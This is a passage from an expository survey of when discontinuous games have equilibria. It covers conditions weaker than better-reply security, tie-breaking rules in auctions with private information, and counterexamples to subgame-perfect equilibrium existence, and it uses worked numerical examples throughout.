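Better-reply security can also fail in a game with an obvious best choice. McLennan and colleagues give an example with one player, who chooses x from 0 to 1 and receives (x − 1/2)², except that choosing 0 gives a payoff of 0. The best choice is 1, which gives 1/4. The payoff also approaches 1/4 as x falls towards 0. Choosing 0 is not an equilibrium, because choosing 1 gives more, but the player cannot secure more than the limit payoff of 1/4, as better-reply security requires.

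Their weaker condition covers this game. It also lets a player secure a payoff with several strategies, each used against a different part of the region around the others' strategies. Their most general version holds in every game that has an equilibrium. They point out that this does not make it a practical test, because the argument that it holds in such games starts from a known equilibrium.

Most later work has relaxed Reny's condition in one of two ways:

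- Some conditions allow more flexible deviations. Barelli and Meneghel (2013) let a player's reply vary with the others' strategies, as long as the set of replies has a closed graph. Reny's review combines this with several other conditions. Crettez, Nessah and Tazdaït (2025), in *A Weakening of Reny's Robust Better-Reply Correspondence Property*, weaken the result further, and they also allow payoffs that are not quasiconcave.
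- Others are easier to check. Prokopovych and Yannelis (2014) give a condition on single actions that concerns the players' total gain from deviating. For any set of deviations, one for each player, there must be a set of replacements that works whatever the players are doing. The replacements' total gain must be at least that of the original deviations, less any small amount, even if the players' actions then shift slightly. The sum of payoffs does not have to be upper semicontinuous by itself.

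Verifying the more general conditions can take more work than finding an equilibrium directly. Reny describes this as a trade-off between how widely conditions apply and how easy they are to check.

### A procurement rule in Morocco

Morocco changed its rules for public works and service contracts in March 2023. Until then, the lowest bidder won. *The Moroccan Public Procurement Game* (Riane, 2026) studies the new rule, which compares bids with a reference price, the average of the authority's cost estimate and the mean bid. The contract goes to the bid closest to the reference price from below, or to the lowest bid if all are above it. A lottery breaks ties.

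Suppose there are two bidders, the estimate is 100 and the lowest admissible bid is 73. If both bids are below 100, the one closer to 100 wins unless its distance from 100 is less than a third of the other's. A bid of 91 beats a bid of 73 because its distance is 9, exactly a third of the other's 27. A bid of 92 loses to 73 because 92 is above the reference price of 91.25.

The game has no pure equilibrium. If one bidder always bids 80, the other can win for certain by bidding 81, and the first would then want to change. Riane finds two mixed equilibria, both without atoms. In one, each bidder draws a bid uniformly from 73 to 91 half the time, and uniformly from 91 to 97 otherwise.

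To check this, suppose a bidder bids 82, at a distance of 18. They win if the rival's distance is between 18 and 27 or less than 6, and each of these events has probability 1/4. They therefore win with probability 1/2, as they would with any other bid from 73 to 97. Bids above 97 win less often. The lottery does not affect this equilibrium, because the bidders tie with probability zero.

Somebody always wins the contract, so the bidders' chances of winning sum to 1, but the general theorems are still hard to apply to this game. A bid of 91 wins against 73 and ties with 91. Any higher bid loses to 73, any lower bid loses to 91, and a bid of 91 loses if the rival raises its bid from 91 to 91.01. The game is therefore not uniformly payoff secure, as Riane notes.

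For three or more bidders, Riane adapts Dasgupta and Maskin's proof. The payoffs jump at points that depend on the sum of the rivals' bids rather than on one rival's bid. The step that deals with these jumps can still work, because the sum of independent random bids, like a single bid, takes only countably many values with positive probability.

The step that uses weak lower semicontinuity is less convincing. The condition requires the weights on moving up and moving down to be the same whatever the rivals bid, but Riane argues only that a bidder can always avoid a jump by moving in one direction or the other. Suppose the estimate is again 100 and one of three bidders bids 94. If the other two both bid 85, the reference price is exactly 94. The bidder wins but would lose by bidding any higher, so all the weight must be on moving down. If the others bid 94 and 90, the bidder ties for first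 place and would lose by bidding any lower, so at least half the weight must be on moving up, which contradicts the first case.

We can verify the two-bidder equilibria directly, so they do not depend on this argument. With more bidders, an equilibrium may well exist, but this proof does not establish it.

### Contests in which players share atoms

*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) studies contests in which players choose positions and the player closest to a random target wins. Tied players share the prize equally. The model covers shops choosing locations and forecasters competing to be closest to the actual outcome.

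Reny's theorem has a version for symmetric games that suits these contests. The prizes always add up to 1, so if all n players use the same strategy, each gets 1/n on average. Payoffs therefore cannot jump when the players change their common strategy. It remains only to show that if some deviation earns more than 1/n, some deviation still does when the others change their strategy slightly. Frongillo and colleagues conclude that a symmetric mixed equilibrium exists for any number of players, provided the set of positions is finite or compact.

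They also find pure equilibria when there are enough players. Suppose ten forecasters all know that an event has a probability of 0.7, and the forecast closest to the outcome wins. In one equilibrium, seven forecasters report 1 and three report 0. Each wins with probability 0.1, since 0.7/7 and 0.3/3 are both 0.1. A forecaster who moved from 1 to 0 would win with probability 0.3/4 = 0.075, and one who moved from 0 to 1 would win with probability 0.7/8 = 0.0875. A forecaster who honestly reported 0.7 would never win, because someone else would always be exactly right.

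Here the players share atoms, unlike two firms competing on price. A forecaster tied at 1 cannot break the tie in their favour by moving slightly, because any other forecast is further from the outcome when the event happens. The tie-breaking rule therefore affects what everyone earns. If the organisers always gave the prize to the tied forecaster who entered first, the same reports could still be an equilibrium, with the first entrant at 1 and the second at 0. The first would win with probability 0.7, the second with 0.3, and the other eight never.

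## Ties between players with private information

Almost every tie-breaking rule so far has depended only on the players' actions. Such a rule is enough for the two shops at the border, where one division of the customers supports an equilibrium. If players have private information, the division that keeps them from deviating may depend on what they know, but a rule based only on bids resolves a tie at a given bid the same way whatever the bidders know.

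Economists call a player's private information their *type*. A tie-breaking rule that ignores types is *type-independent*. Lebrun's auction involves private information, but it has an equilibrium under a type-independent rule that lets bidder 2 win every tie. *Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2002) shows that some games have no equilibrium under any type-independent rule. These games do have an equilibrium if the players can send messages that affect the outcome only when there is a tie.

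### An auction where the rival's type matters

Two bidders compete in a first-price auction. Their types, t₁ and t₂, are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The prize is worth 5 + t₁ − 4t₂ to bidder 1 and 5 + t₂ − 4t₁ to bidder 2. For example, if t₁ = 0.9 and t₂ = 0.2, the prize is worth 5.10 to bidder 1 and 1.60 to bidder 2. A bidder who wins against every type of rival gets a prize worth, on average, 3 plus the bidder's own type.

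Suppose first that bids must be in whole cents and a coin toss breaks ties. In one equilibrium, types below about 0.515 bid 3.50 and higher types bid 3.51. High types gain by beating low types, because the prize is valuable when the rival's type is low, but they lose by beating each other, because the prize is then worth less than 3 on average. So nobody wants to bid 3.52, which would beat everyone.

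With a continuum of bids, the high types want to bid as little as possible above the low types, but there is no lowest bid above theirs. The auction has no equilibrium if a coin toss breaks ties, or under any other type-independent rule that gives both bidders some chance of winning a tie.

The 2002 paper claimed that no type-independent rule would work. *Supplement to Corrigendum to "Communication and Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games of Incomplete Information"* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2004) reports a counterexample by Andreas Blume, in which bidder 1 wins every tie. In equilibrium, bidder 2 always bids 3.50, and bidder 1 bids 3.50 if t₁ is at least 0.5 and 3.50 − εt₁ otherwise, where ε is a small positive number.

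Bidder 1 wins a prize worth 3 + t₁ on average by bidding 3.50, so only types above 0.5 want to win. Bidder 2 wins only when t₁ is below 0.5, and the prize is then worth 4 + t₂ on average. Bidder 2 would also beat the higher types by bidding more, but the prize is worth only 2 + t₂ against them. Bidder 2 would save very little by bidding slightly less, and would lose to the types closest to 0, against whom the prize is worth most.

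In this equilibrium, bidder 1's low types bid less as their type rises. This doesn't reduce their payoff, because they lose anyway. Jackson and colleagues therefore changed the auction so that losing bids matter too. With some probability below 1/200, there are two prizes. In that case, the auctioneer draws a number uniformly from [0, 6] and gives a free prize to each bidder who bid more than that number.

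The new auction has no equilibrium under any type-independent rule. The proof supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction:

1. Raising a bid always raises the chance of getting a prize, which is worth more to a higher type. Higher types therefore bid at least as much as lower types.
2. Both bidders have the same lowest bid, b. If one bidder's lowest bid were below the other's, raising it slightly would improve the chance of a free prize at no cost. Also, b is below 4.75. A single prize is worth at most 4.33 on average, even if the higher type always wins it, so at a price of 4.75 or more somebody would lose money.
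3. Both bidders bid b with positive probability. If bidder 2 did not, bidder 1's lowest types would almost never win a single prize. They could profit by bidding slightly more and beating bidder 2's lowest types, against whom the prize is worth almost 5.
4. Suppose each bidder sometimes wins ties at b, and take two types of bidder 1 that bid b. The lower type must be willing to win a tie, or it would bid slightly less. The higher type then strictly prefers to win, and would bid slightly more. So one bidder, say bidder 1, must win every tie at b.
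5. Bidder 2 must then always bid b. Suppose only types up to some τ below 1 do so. Types just below τ must not want to outbid the types of bidder 1 that bid b. The prize is worth even less against bidder 1's higher types, so bidder 2's types just above τ would gain by lowering their bids towards b.
6. Since bidder 2 always bids b, bidder 1's type 0 wins a prize worth 3 on average, so b is at most 3. But bidder 2 never wins a single prize, and could win one worth at least 3 + t₂ on average by bidding just above b.

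### Messages at ties

Now suppose that both bidders always bid 3.50 and then announce whether their type is low (below 0.5) or high. A bidder who announces "high" beats one who announces "low", and a coin toss decides if the announcements are the same. If the rival follows this plan and is truthful, a bidder's expected payoffs in the auction with one prize are:

| Bidder's type | Bid 3.50, announce "low" | Bid 3.50, announce "high" | Bid slightly more | Bid less |
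|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | −0.125 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.025 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.475 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0 |

Every type does best by bidding 3.50 and telling the truth. These strategies are also an equilibrium when there may be a second prize, because the announcements don't affect who gets a free prize and the chance of one is too small to justify a different bid.

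The announcements replace the extra cent that high types bid on the grid. In both cases, high types beat low types, and a coin toss decides between bidders of the same type. As the grid becomes finer, the bids of the two types converge. In the limit they are equal and no longer reveal who has the high type, so the players have to announce their types.

Jackson, Simon and colleagues prove that messages of this kind restore existence in general. Jackson and Swinkels state a version of the theorem in their 1999 draft:

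*Suppose a game has finitely many players, and each player's actions and types form compact metric spaces. The possible outcomes at each action profile form an upper hemicontinuous correspondence with non-empty, convex and compact values, and utilities are continuous in outcomes, actions and types. The joint distribution of types has a continuous density relative to independent draws with the same individual distributions. Then, if players also announce their types, and the announcements affect only outcomes that the actions leave open, some tie-breaking rule gives an equilibrium in which everyone is truthful.*

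In Simon and Zame's theorem for games without private information, the tie-breaking rule chooses payoffs. When players have private information, it chooses outcomes, such as who gets the prize, because an auctioneer can't observe what the prize is worth to each bidder.

The condition on the joint distribution holds whenever types are independent or there are finitely many types. It fails if two players' types are both uniform on [0, 1] and always equal. It can hold when types are almost always close to each other.

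The proof again takes a limit of equilibria on finer and finer grids, but it records how the outcome depends on types as well as actions. Taking the limit this way also explains why players tell the truth about their types. In a finite game, a bidder of type 0.2 could have copied the bids of type 0.8 and chose not to. Falsely announcing 0.8 in the limit gives the bidder only what copying those bids would have given on a very fine grid, so the bidder gains nothing by lying.

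The solution has to include truthful reporting, because a tie-breaking rule that depends on types is useless if players won't reveal them. Reny had doubted that Simon and Zame's approach could help with auctions, because the rules of an auction can't leave payoffs unspecified. Jackson and Swinkels reply that the rules can do so if the tie-breaking rule gives bidders a reason to reveal the information it depends on. Still, few sellers ask tied bidders about their types, and it is easier to accept the announcements as a way to represent tiny differences between bids than as something that happens in a real auction.

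### Knowing about two things at once

Jackson and Swinkels find a similar failure in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. To illustrate, suppose there are two bidders. The prize has a private part, worth 0 or 1 to each bidder, and a common part, worth 0 or 4 to both. Each bidder knows their own private part, and 95% of the time they also know the common part. We assume that an uninformed bidder, who doesn't know the common part, has a private part of 0.

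An informed bidder bids what the prize is worth to them, which is 0, 1, 4 or 5. An uninformed bidder wants to beat another uninformed bidder, because the prize is then worth 2 on average. But beating an informed bidder who bids 1 means paying 1 for a prize worth nothing, since the common part must be 0. Each uninformed bidder therefore wants to stay below 1 while outbidding the other if the other is also uninformed, but there is no highest bid below 1.

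If tied bidders announce whether they are informed, and informed bidders win ties against uninformed ones, uninformed bidders can safely bid 1. The original auction has equilibria in weakly dominated bids, such as one bidder always bidding 6 while the other always bids 0. Jackson and Swinkels note that with three bidders, their example has no undominated equilibrium under any type-independent tie-breaking rule.

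*Non-Existence of Equilibrium in Vickrey, Second-Price, and English Auctions* (Jackson, 2005) shows that an equilibrium can also fail to exist in English auctions, where the price rises until one bidder is left. In Jackson's example, an equilibrium exists only if the prize's value is purely private or purely common.

### Auctions where ties don't matter

In an auction with *private values*, what a prize is worth to a bidder doesn't depend on what the others know. For these auctions, Jackson and Swinkels (2005), in *Existence of Equilibrium in Single and Double Private Value Auctions*, prove that an equilibrium exists under ordinary tie-breaking rules if the distribution of values is atomless. For a first-price auction, the argument has three steps:

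1. The theorem with announcements gives an equilibrium under some tie-breaking rule that may depend on types.
2. In this equilibrium, ties that matter have probability zero. A bidder who ties at b wants to win if their value is above b and to lose if it is below b, and a value of exactly b has probability zero. Anyone whom the rule sometimes disappoints could get what they want by bidding slightly more or less. The rule would therefore have to satisfy every tied bidder, but it can't give one prize to several bidders who want it, or leave it with nobody if they would all rather lose.
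3. The same bids are an equilibrium under a coin toss, or any other rule, because the bidders almost never tie, and creating a tie is no better than bidding slightly more or less.

The second step fails in the auction where the prize is worth 5 plus a bidder's own type minus four times the rival's type, because whether a bidder wants to win depends on which rival types they tie with. Lebrun's auction has private values but violates the condition on their distribution, since bidder 1's value is always 0.

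Jackson and Swinkels allow values to be correlated and bidders to want several units. Their theorem also covers *double auctions*, where buyers submit bids and sellers submit asking prices. In these auctions it is often an equilibrium for every buyer to bid 0 and every seller to ask for a very high price, so proving that an equilibrium exists does not show that there is one with trade.

For example, suppose one buyer's value and one seller's cost are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. If the bid is at least the asking price, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, the buyer always bids 0, the seller always asks 1, and they never trade. In another, a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c asks 2c/3 + 1/4. They trade whenever v is at least c + 1/4, which happens 28% of the time.

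Jackson and Swinkels prove that some equilibrium always has a positive probability of trade. They add an outside trader who, with a small probability, makes random offers. Bidders then risk missing a profitable trade if they make hopeless offers, and Jackson and Swinkels use this to show that trade between the bidders doesn't vanish as the outside trader's probability goes to zero. De Castro (2006), in *Corrigendum to "Existence of Equilibrium in Single and Double Private Value Auctions"*, found an error in the last part of this proof. He repaired it by having the outside trader sometimes buy and sometimes sell, so the theorem still holds.

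Govindan and Wilson, in *Existence of Equilibria in Private-Value Auctions*, avoid having to break ties in another way, by starting with a modified first-price auction in which every highest bidder wins a copy of the item. This auction can have equilibria that are useless for the original one, such as everyone bidding 0 and getting a free copy, so the proof needs a further step to reach an equilibrium of the auction with only one item. Their result allows any joint distribution of values with a positive, continuous density on a hypercube.

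### The same equilibria under every rule

A class of games is *invariant* if changing the tie-breaking rule doesn't change the set of equilibria. *Invariance of the equilibrium set of games with an endogenous sharing rule* (Carmona and Podczeck, 2018) gives conditions for invariance and applies them to price competition with convex costs, elections and contests.

*Invariant equilibria and classes of equivalent games* (Allison, Bagh and Lepore, 2022) uses a condition called *superior payoff matching*. At every action profile, each player must have a deviation that gives them at least, or almost, the highest payoff they could receive near that profile under any of the rules being compared.

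In an equilibrium, each player must then get this highest payoff, since otherwise they would deviate. If we switch to another rule that also gives players their highest payoffs at these profiles, their equilibrium payoffs stay the same. No deviation can be profitable under the new rule, because the player could have matched its payoff under the old rule, contradicting the original equilibrium.

The two identical shops satisfy the condition, because each can undercut the other. The shops at the border don't, because an equal split gives shop 2 more than it could get by moving away.

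*Invariant Equilibrium in Discontinuous Bayesian Games* (Allison and Lepore, 2024) extends these results to players with private information. Its existence theorem needs only one game in the class to satisfy a *weak efficiency* condition. Roughly, if all players could receive their highest payoffs at the same profile, that game must give them those payoffs. The game is then better-reply secure, so it has an equilibrium, which by invariance is also an equilibrium of the other games. Checking one game in this way can be easier than checking each game separately, since some of them may not even be payoff secure.

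### Comparing unilateral gains with the total

Better-reply security is hard to verify directly with private information, because a strategy now specifies a distribution of actions for every type. Olszewski and Siegel therefore look for a condition that uses payoffs from actions as far as possible. They assume that types are independent. A game has *improving deviations* if it meets three requirements:

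- At every strategy profile, each player has a replacement strategy that costs them almost nothing, and whose payoff doesn't jump when the others change their strategies slightly.
- There is an upper semicontinuous function W of types and actions that is never below the sum of the players' payoffs.
- At every strategy profile where somebody's payoff jumps, the players' payoffs from replacing their strategies one at a time add up to more than the expected value of W.

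Such a game has an equilibrium. Near any profile where payoffs jump, the players' total payoff can exceed the expected value of W only by a negligible amount. The payoffs from the separate replacements add up to more, so at least one player gains by deviating, even if the others then change their strategies slightly, as better-reply security requires.

*Favorable tie-breaking* adapts the condition to games where payoffs jump only at ties. Each player's replacement must avoid the ties that matter, and the third requirement applies only to profiles where such ties have positive probability.

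Suppose two bidders in an all-pay auction have values that are independently 1 or 3 with equal probability, and both always bid 0.50. If the bidder with the higher value won every tie, the prize would be worth 2.50 to the winner on average, and the bidders would get 1.50 in total after paying their bids. This total can serve as W. If either bidder alone bids slightly more, that bidder always wins and gets almost 2 − 0.50 = 1.50 on average. The payoffs from these two separate deviations add up to almost 3, twice the expected value of W.

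The same comparison explains why a prize must have zero probability of being worthless to a player. If both bidders bid 0 in the all-pay version of Lebrun's auction, bidder 2 could win the tie, so W is at least v. Bidder 1 gains nothing by winning, so the payoffs from the separate deviations add up to at most v, and the strict inequality fails.

Simon's condition, reciprocal upper semicontinuity, is too strong even for the all-pay auction with values of 1 and 3. Suppose bidder 1 bids just below 0.20 when their value is 1 and 0.40 when it is 3, while bidder 2 bids just below 0.40 when their value is 1 and 0.20 when it is 3. When the bids just below 0.20 and 0.40 rise to exactly those amounts, the bidders tie at each amount with probability 1/4. In each tie, the bidder with value 3, who would have won before, now loses half the time to the bidder with value 1. Both bidders' expected payoffs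 fall by 0.25, which violates Simon's condition.

Olszewski and Siegel also apply their condition to first-price auctions where the prize is worth the same to every bidder. The bidders' signals about this value are independent and continuously distributed, and the value strictly increases with each signal. At a tie, a bidder with a high signal may want to win while one with a low signal may want to lose, so each bidder's replacement can be slightly higher or slightly lower. The total payoff is continuous because it is the prize's value minus the winning bid, so W can equal it.

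If the prize's value depends on who wins, this may not work. Suppose both bidders always bid 3.50 in the auction where the prize is worth 5 plus the winner's type minus four times the loser's. By bidding slightly more or less, a bidder can earn t − 0.50 if their type t is above 0.50 and nothing otherwise, which averages 0.125. The two bidders' average payoffs from deviating separately add up to 0.25. But W has to include the case where the higher type wins every tie, which would give the bidders 0.83 in total, so the condition fails.

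### Where existence is still unproved

Olszewski and Siegel name first-price auctions with interdependent values and correlated signals as an open case. Values are *interdependent* if what one bidder knows can affect how much the prize is worth to another. The examples without an equilibrium don't settle whether the usual models of this kind have one, because in those models good news for one bidder is never bad news for the others.

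Researchers have solved some special cases. Reny and Zamir (2004) give conditions for a pure equilibrium in which bids never fall as signals rise. They assume that bidders' signals are *affiliated*, which roughly means that a higher signal for one bidder makes higher signals for the others more likely. Govindan and Wilson (2010) cover the case of two bidders.

No general existence proof seems to have appeared since 2023. Recent papers on correlated signals, such as *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025) and *On the Complexity of Mixed Equilibria in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2026), study how to compute equilibria and how hard that is. Bich and Laraki show that many auctions with correlated types have at least an approximate equilibrium.

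## Games played in stages: the indifferent responder

In auctions and pricing games, payoffs jump because winning differs from losing. When players move in turn, an earlier player's payoff can jump even if every payoff varies continuously with everyone's actions, because a later player may switch replies when the earlier player's action crosses a point where the later player is indifferent between them.

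### The ultimatum game

A proposer offers a responder a share x of one unit of money, where x is any number from 0 to 1. The responder sees the offer and then accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, they get x and the proposer gets 1 − x. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. For each reply, both payoffs are continuous in x.

The responder gains by accepting any positive offer and is indifferent when the offer is 0. Suppose they accept an offer of 0 with probability r. Offering 0 then earns the proposer r on average, while offering 0.01 earns 0.99 and offering 0.001 earns 0.999. If r is 1, offering 0 is best. If r is below 1, no offer is best, because the proposer can approach a payoff of 1 but never reach it.

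This argument assumes that the responder accepts every positive offer, which a Nash equilibrium doesn't require. If the responder plans to reject anything below 0.40 and the proposer offers 0.40, neither can gain by changing their plan. But if the proposer did offer 0.30, the responder would do better to take it. *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (Rasmusen 2005) sets out the standard way to exclude such empty threats. A *subgame* is what remains of a game after a sequence of moves that everyone has seen, and the whole game also counts as one. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a strategy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach. The ultimatum game has only one subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the proposer offers 0 and the responder accepts every offer.

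Khan and colleagues' objection that a new tie-breaking rule makes a new game doesn't apply to the ultimatum game, because the responder decides what happens at an offer of 0. Accepting, rejecting and tossing a coin are all best responses to that offer, but only accepting is part of an equilibrium. In Lebrun's auction, by contrast, the coin toss is part of the rules, so replacing it changes the game.

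Rasmusen discusses a plaintiff who makes a take-it-or-leave-it settlement demand to a defendant who expects to lose 60 by going to trial. In equilibrium the plaintiff demands 60 and the defendant, who is indifferent, accepts. If the defendant rejected 60, the plaintiff would have no best demand, because the defendant would accept any lower demand and there is no highest demand below 60. The equilibrium therefore requires the defendant to accept, though newcomers often find this arbitrary. If demands must be in whole cents, there is a second equilibrium in which the defendant rejects 60 and the plaintiff demands 59.99.

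Giving the defendant a sense of fairness doesn't remove the indifference. If the indignation of accepting a greedy demand is as bad as losing 10, the plaintiff demands 50, and the defendant is again indifferent. Rasmusen concludes that the issue is an unimportant detail of modelling, which is true with one responder but not with two.

### Leaders and followers

A leader who commits first often wants to push a follower just to the point of switching actions. Suppose a museum has one guard and two rooms. A thief gains 3 by robbing room A and 1 by robbing room B, but nothing if the guard is in the room. The museum loses 10 if the thief robs A and 1 if the thief robs B. It commits to putting the guard in room A with probability p, and the thief learns p but not which room the guard is in.

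The thief expects 3(1 − p) from room A and p from room B, and these are equal at p = 0.75. Below that, the thief goes to A and the museum loses more than 2.50 on average. Above it, the thief goes to B and the museum loses p, so it wants p as close to 0.75 as possible. At exactly 0.75, it loses 2.50 if the thief chooses A and 0.75 if the thief chooses B. The museum therefore has a best policy only if the indifferent thief always chooses B.

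The museum doesn't have to rely on this. With p = 0.76 the thief strictly prefers B, and the museum loses 0.76 instead of 0.75. The leader can get almost the same payoff by moving slightly off the indifference point, which is the usual justification for assuming that followers break ties in the leader's favour.

This justification for assuming a reply that favours the leader requires some nearby action to make the follower strictly prefer that reply. Suppose the leader chooses x and gets 1 if the follower says yes and 0 if the follower says no. The follower gets −(x − 0.4)² from yes and 0 from no, so they are indifferent at 0.4 and prefer no everywhere else. If they say yes at 0.4 with probability r, the leader gets r there, and there is an equilibrium for every r from 0 to 1. Assuming a favourable reply therefore isn't needed for existence, and it gives the leader 1 at 0.4 when every nearby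 choice gives 0.

### One player at a time

Harris proved in 1985 that favourable replies always solve the existence problem in a large class of games:

*Suppose that finitely many players move one at a time, see all earlier moves, and face no chance events. If the available actions form compact sets that vary continuously with earlier moves, and payoffs are continuous, the game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which nobody randomises.*

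With two players, suppose the second player always chooses, among their best replies, the one that is best for the first player. The first player's payoff can then jump up at an indifference point but never down, so it is upper semicontinuous in their action and has a maximum. The second player needs to break ties this way only after the maximising action. After any other action, they can use any best reply, since none would give the first player more than this maximum. In longer games we work backwards in the same way, and can break ties against a player who deviates.

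The theorem also covers games that never end, provided that payoffs are continuous, which makes events in the distant future matter very little. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger (2016), in *Equilibrium existence for large perfect information games*, prove existence for continuous preferences by a different method, which doesn't depend on the game's length. Without continuity, an endless game may not have even an approximate equilibrium, as Flesch, Kuipers and colleagues (2014) show with an example in *Non-existence of subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium in perfect information games with infinite horizon*.

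### Two players at a time

The theorem fails if two players can move at once. Robson, Harris and Reny (1995), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Continuous Games with Almost Perfect Information*, give a counterexample with two stages and two players in each, which Myerson and Reny (2015), in *Sequential Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Types and Actions*, restate. In the first stage, player 1 chooses a number a from −1 to 1 while player 2 chooses L or R. Players 3 and 4 see both choices, and then each choose L or R simultaneously. The payoffs are:

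- Players 3 and 4 each get a by choosing R and −a by choosing L.
- Player 2 wants to match player 3. Choosing L pays 1 for a match and −1 otherwise. Choosing R pays 2 for a match and −2 otherwise.
- Player 1 loses 10 if players 3 and 4 choose differently. Player 1 also gains |a| if players 2 and 3 choose differently, or loses |a| if they match, and loses a² in any case.

All these payoffs are continuous in a. To show that there is no subgame-perfect equilibrium, let q be the probability that player 2 chooses L.

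1. If a is positive, players 3 and 4 both choose R. If it is negative, they both choose L. In either case player 1 expects a(2q − 1) − a². The maximum of this expression is (q − 1/2)², at a = q − 1/2.
2. Suppose q is above 1/2. Player 1 can get a positive payoff by choosing a = q − 1/2, and can get at most 0 by choosing 0, so a must be positive. Player 3 then chooses R, and player 2 should always choose R too, which makes q equal to 0. If q is below 1/2, a must be negative, and player 2 should always choose L. Both cases are contradictions, so q is 1/2.
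3. When q is 1/2, player 1 gets −a² by choosing any a other than 0. This approaches 0 but never reaches it. Player 1 therefore has a best choice only if that choice is 0 and players 3 and 4 are certain to match there.
4. Players 3 and 4 randomise independently, so they can be certain to match only if neither randomises. They may reply differently to player 2's L and R, but each reply must be a definite one. Player 2 then gets either 1 or −1 by choosing L, and either 2 or −2 by choosing R. These are never equal, so player 2 won't randomise, and q can't be 1/2.

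The last step depends on L and R having different stakes. If a match gave a payoff of 1 and a mismatch −1 for both L and R, players 3 and 4 could copy player 2 whenever a was 0. Player 2 would get 1 from either choice and could choose between them by tossing a coin, and the game would have an equilibrium.

Harris (1990), in *The Existence of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium in Games with Simultaneous Moves*, explains why no counterexample can have fewer players in either stage. A single player in the second stage who is indifferent between two replies can produce any average of them by randomising. The possible payoffs from the second stage then form convex sets, so Simon and Zame's theorem gives an equilibrium of the first stage. A single player in the first stage can choose the best outcome available, as in the ultimatum game.

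### How the signal disappears

The game does have approximate equilibria. Suppose player 1 chooses δ or −δ with equal probability, player 2 tosses a coin, and players 3 and 4 both follow the sign of a. Player 2 gets 0 on average from either choice. Player 1 gets −δ² and could gain at most δ² by deviating, or 0.0001 when δ = 0.01.

These two atoms keep player 2 indifferent, as atoms on either side of an indifference point do in a simultaneous game. Here, players 3 and 4 also see which atom player 1 has chosen. They use the sign of a as a shared coin toss, so they always match, yet each is equally likely to choose L or R.

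A single atom would not work. If player 1 always chose 0.01, players 2, 3 and 4 would all choose R. Player 1 would then get about −0.01, but could get 0.25 by switching to −0.5.

As δ shrinks to 0, the two atoms merge at 0 and the sign disappears. In the limiting outcome, player 1 always chooses 0, while players 3 and 4 still match and are equally likely to choose either side. No strategies can produce this outcome, because players 3 and 4 no longer have a sign to coordinate on. If each tossed a separate coin, they would mismatch half the time, and player 1 would lose 5 on average. Myerson and Reny call this problem "strategic entanglement" and note that it occurs in every sequence of approximate equilibria of this game whose errors shrink to zero.

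Restricting player 1 to a grid leads to the same difficulty. In *Sequential Equilibria of Games with Infinite Sets of Types and Actions*, Myerson and Reny (2011) let player 1 choose only multiples of 1/m other than 0. In the unique equilibrium, player 1 chooses 1/m or −1/m with equal probability. If the grid also includes 0, player 1 can instead choose 0 or 1/m with equal probability, and players 3 and 4 choose L at 0 and R at 1/m. Player 2 must then choose L with probability 1/2 + 1/(2m) to keep player 1 willing to mix. The signal is now the difference between 0 and 1/m, which also vanishes as the grid becomes finer.

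### Greyhounds and referees

In an earlier counterexample by Harris, some players produce the signal and the choices of others destroy it. Two punters have bet on a race between two greyhounds, C and D, and can each pay for an injection of any size from 0 to 1. Let s be the total injected. The greyhounds then choose their finishing times from 0 to 1, and two referees each declare a winner. A referee does best by naming the faster dog, and is indifferent if the times are equal. Each punter gets 1 if both referees name the punter's dog and −1 otherwise, minus the size of the punter's own injection.

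A greyhound with time c gets 2c if the first referee names it the winner, and 1 − s(1 − c) if not. It wants to run slowly but still win. If s is positive, each greyhound randomises over times from 1/2 to 1, with the probability of a time of x or less being

G(x) = (2x − 1)/(2x − 1 + s(1 − x)).

All times in that range then give the greyhound an expected payoff of 1. There are no atoms, so the dogs never tie, the referees always agree, and each dog wins half the time. A punter's average payoff is therefore minus the cost of their injection, so they want that cost to be as small as possible.

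With s = 0.1, half of the finishing times are below about 0.524. As s falls to 0, they all converge to 1/2. If neither punter pays for an injection, the greyhounds always tie and the referees have to choose a winner. Suppose the referees independently name C with probabilities p and r. The punters then get 2pr − 1 and 2(1 − p)(1 − r) − 1. At least one of these is negative, and that punter would rather pay for a tiny injection and get almost 0. But a punter who pays would always prefer to pay less, so there is no equilibrium.

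### A public coin toss

Both games have an equilibrium if the later players can see a coin toss. In Robson and colleagues' game, suppose everyone sees the toss after the first stage. If a is 0, players 3 and 4 both choose L after heads and R after tails. Player 2 gets 0 on average from either L or R, so is willing to choose each with equal probability. Player 1 then chooses 0 and gets 0, which is the most player 1 can get. In the greyhound game, the referees could use a coin toss to agree on a winner after a tie.

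Robson and colleagues prove that public randomisation ensures a subgame-perfect equilibrium in general. In Harris's earlier version, players can move simultaneously within each stage, see the results of all earlier stages, and observe a new random number before each stage. Such a game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium if action sets are compact and vary continuously with earlier moves, payoffs are bounded and continuous, and the distribution of any chance event varies continuously with earlier moves.

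The proof works backwards, treating the play that follows each action profile as a tie-breaking rule. Simon and Zame's theorem could supply such a rule, but it requires the possible payoffs at each profile to form a convex set, and the payoffs from later equilibria may not. In the four-player game, suppose player 1 has chosen 0 and player 2 has chosen L. Players 1 and 2 then get (0, 1) if players 3 and 4 both choose L, and (0, −1) if they both choose R. The average is (0, 0), but players 3 and 4 can't produce it without a signal. Player 2 gets 0 only if player 3 chooses L half the time. Player 4's choice then differs from player 3's half the time, whatever player 4 does, so player 1 gets −5 on average.

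A public random number fills this gap by letting players 3 and 4 play one equilibrium for some values of the number and another for the rest, which gives any average of the payoffs. Simon and Zame's theorem then applies to the earlier stage, and players 3 and 4 can carry out whatever rule the theorem gives.

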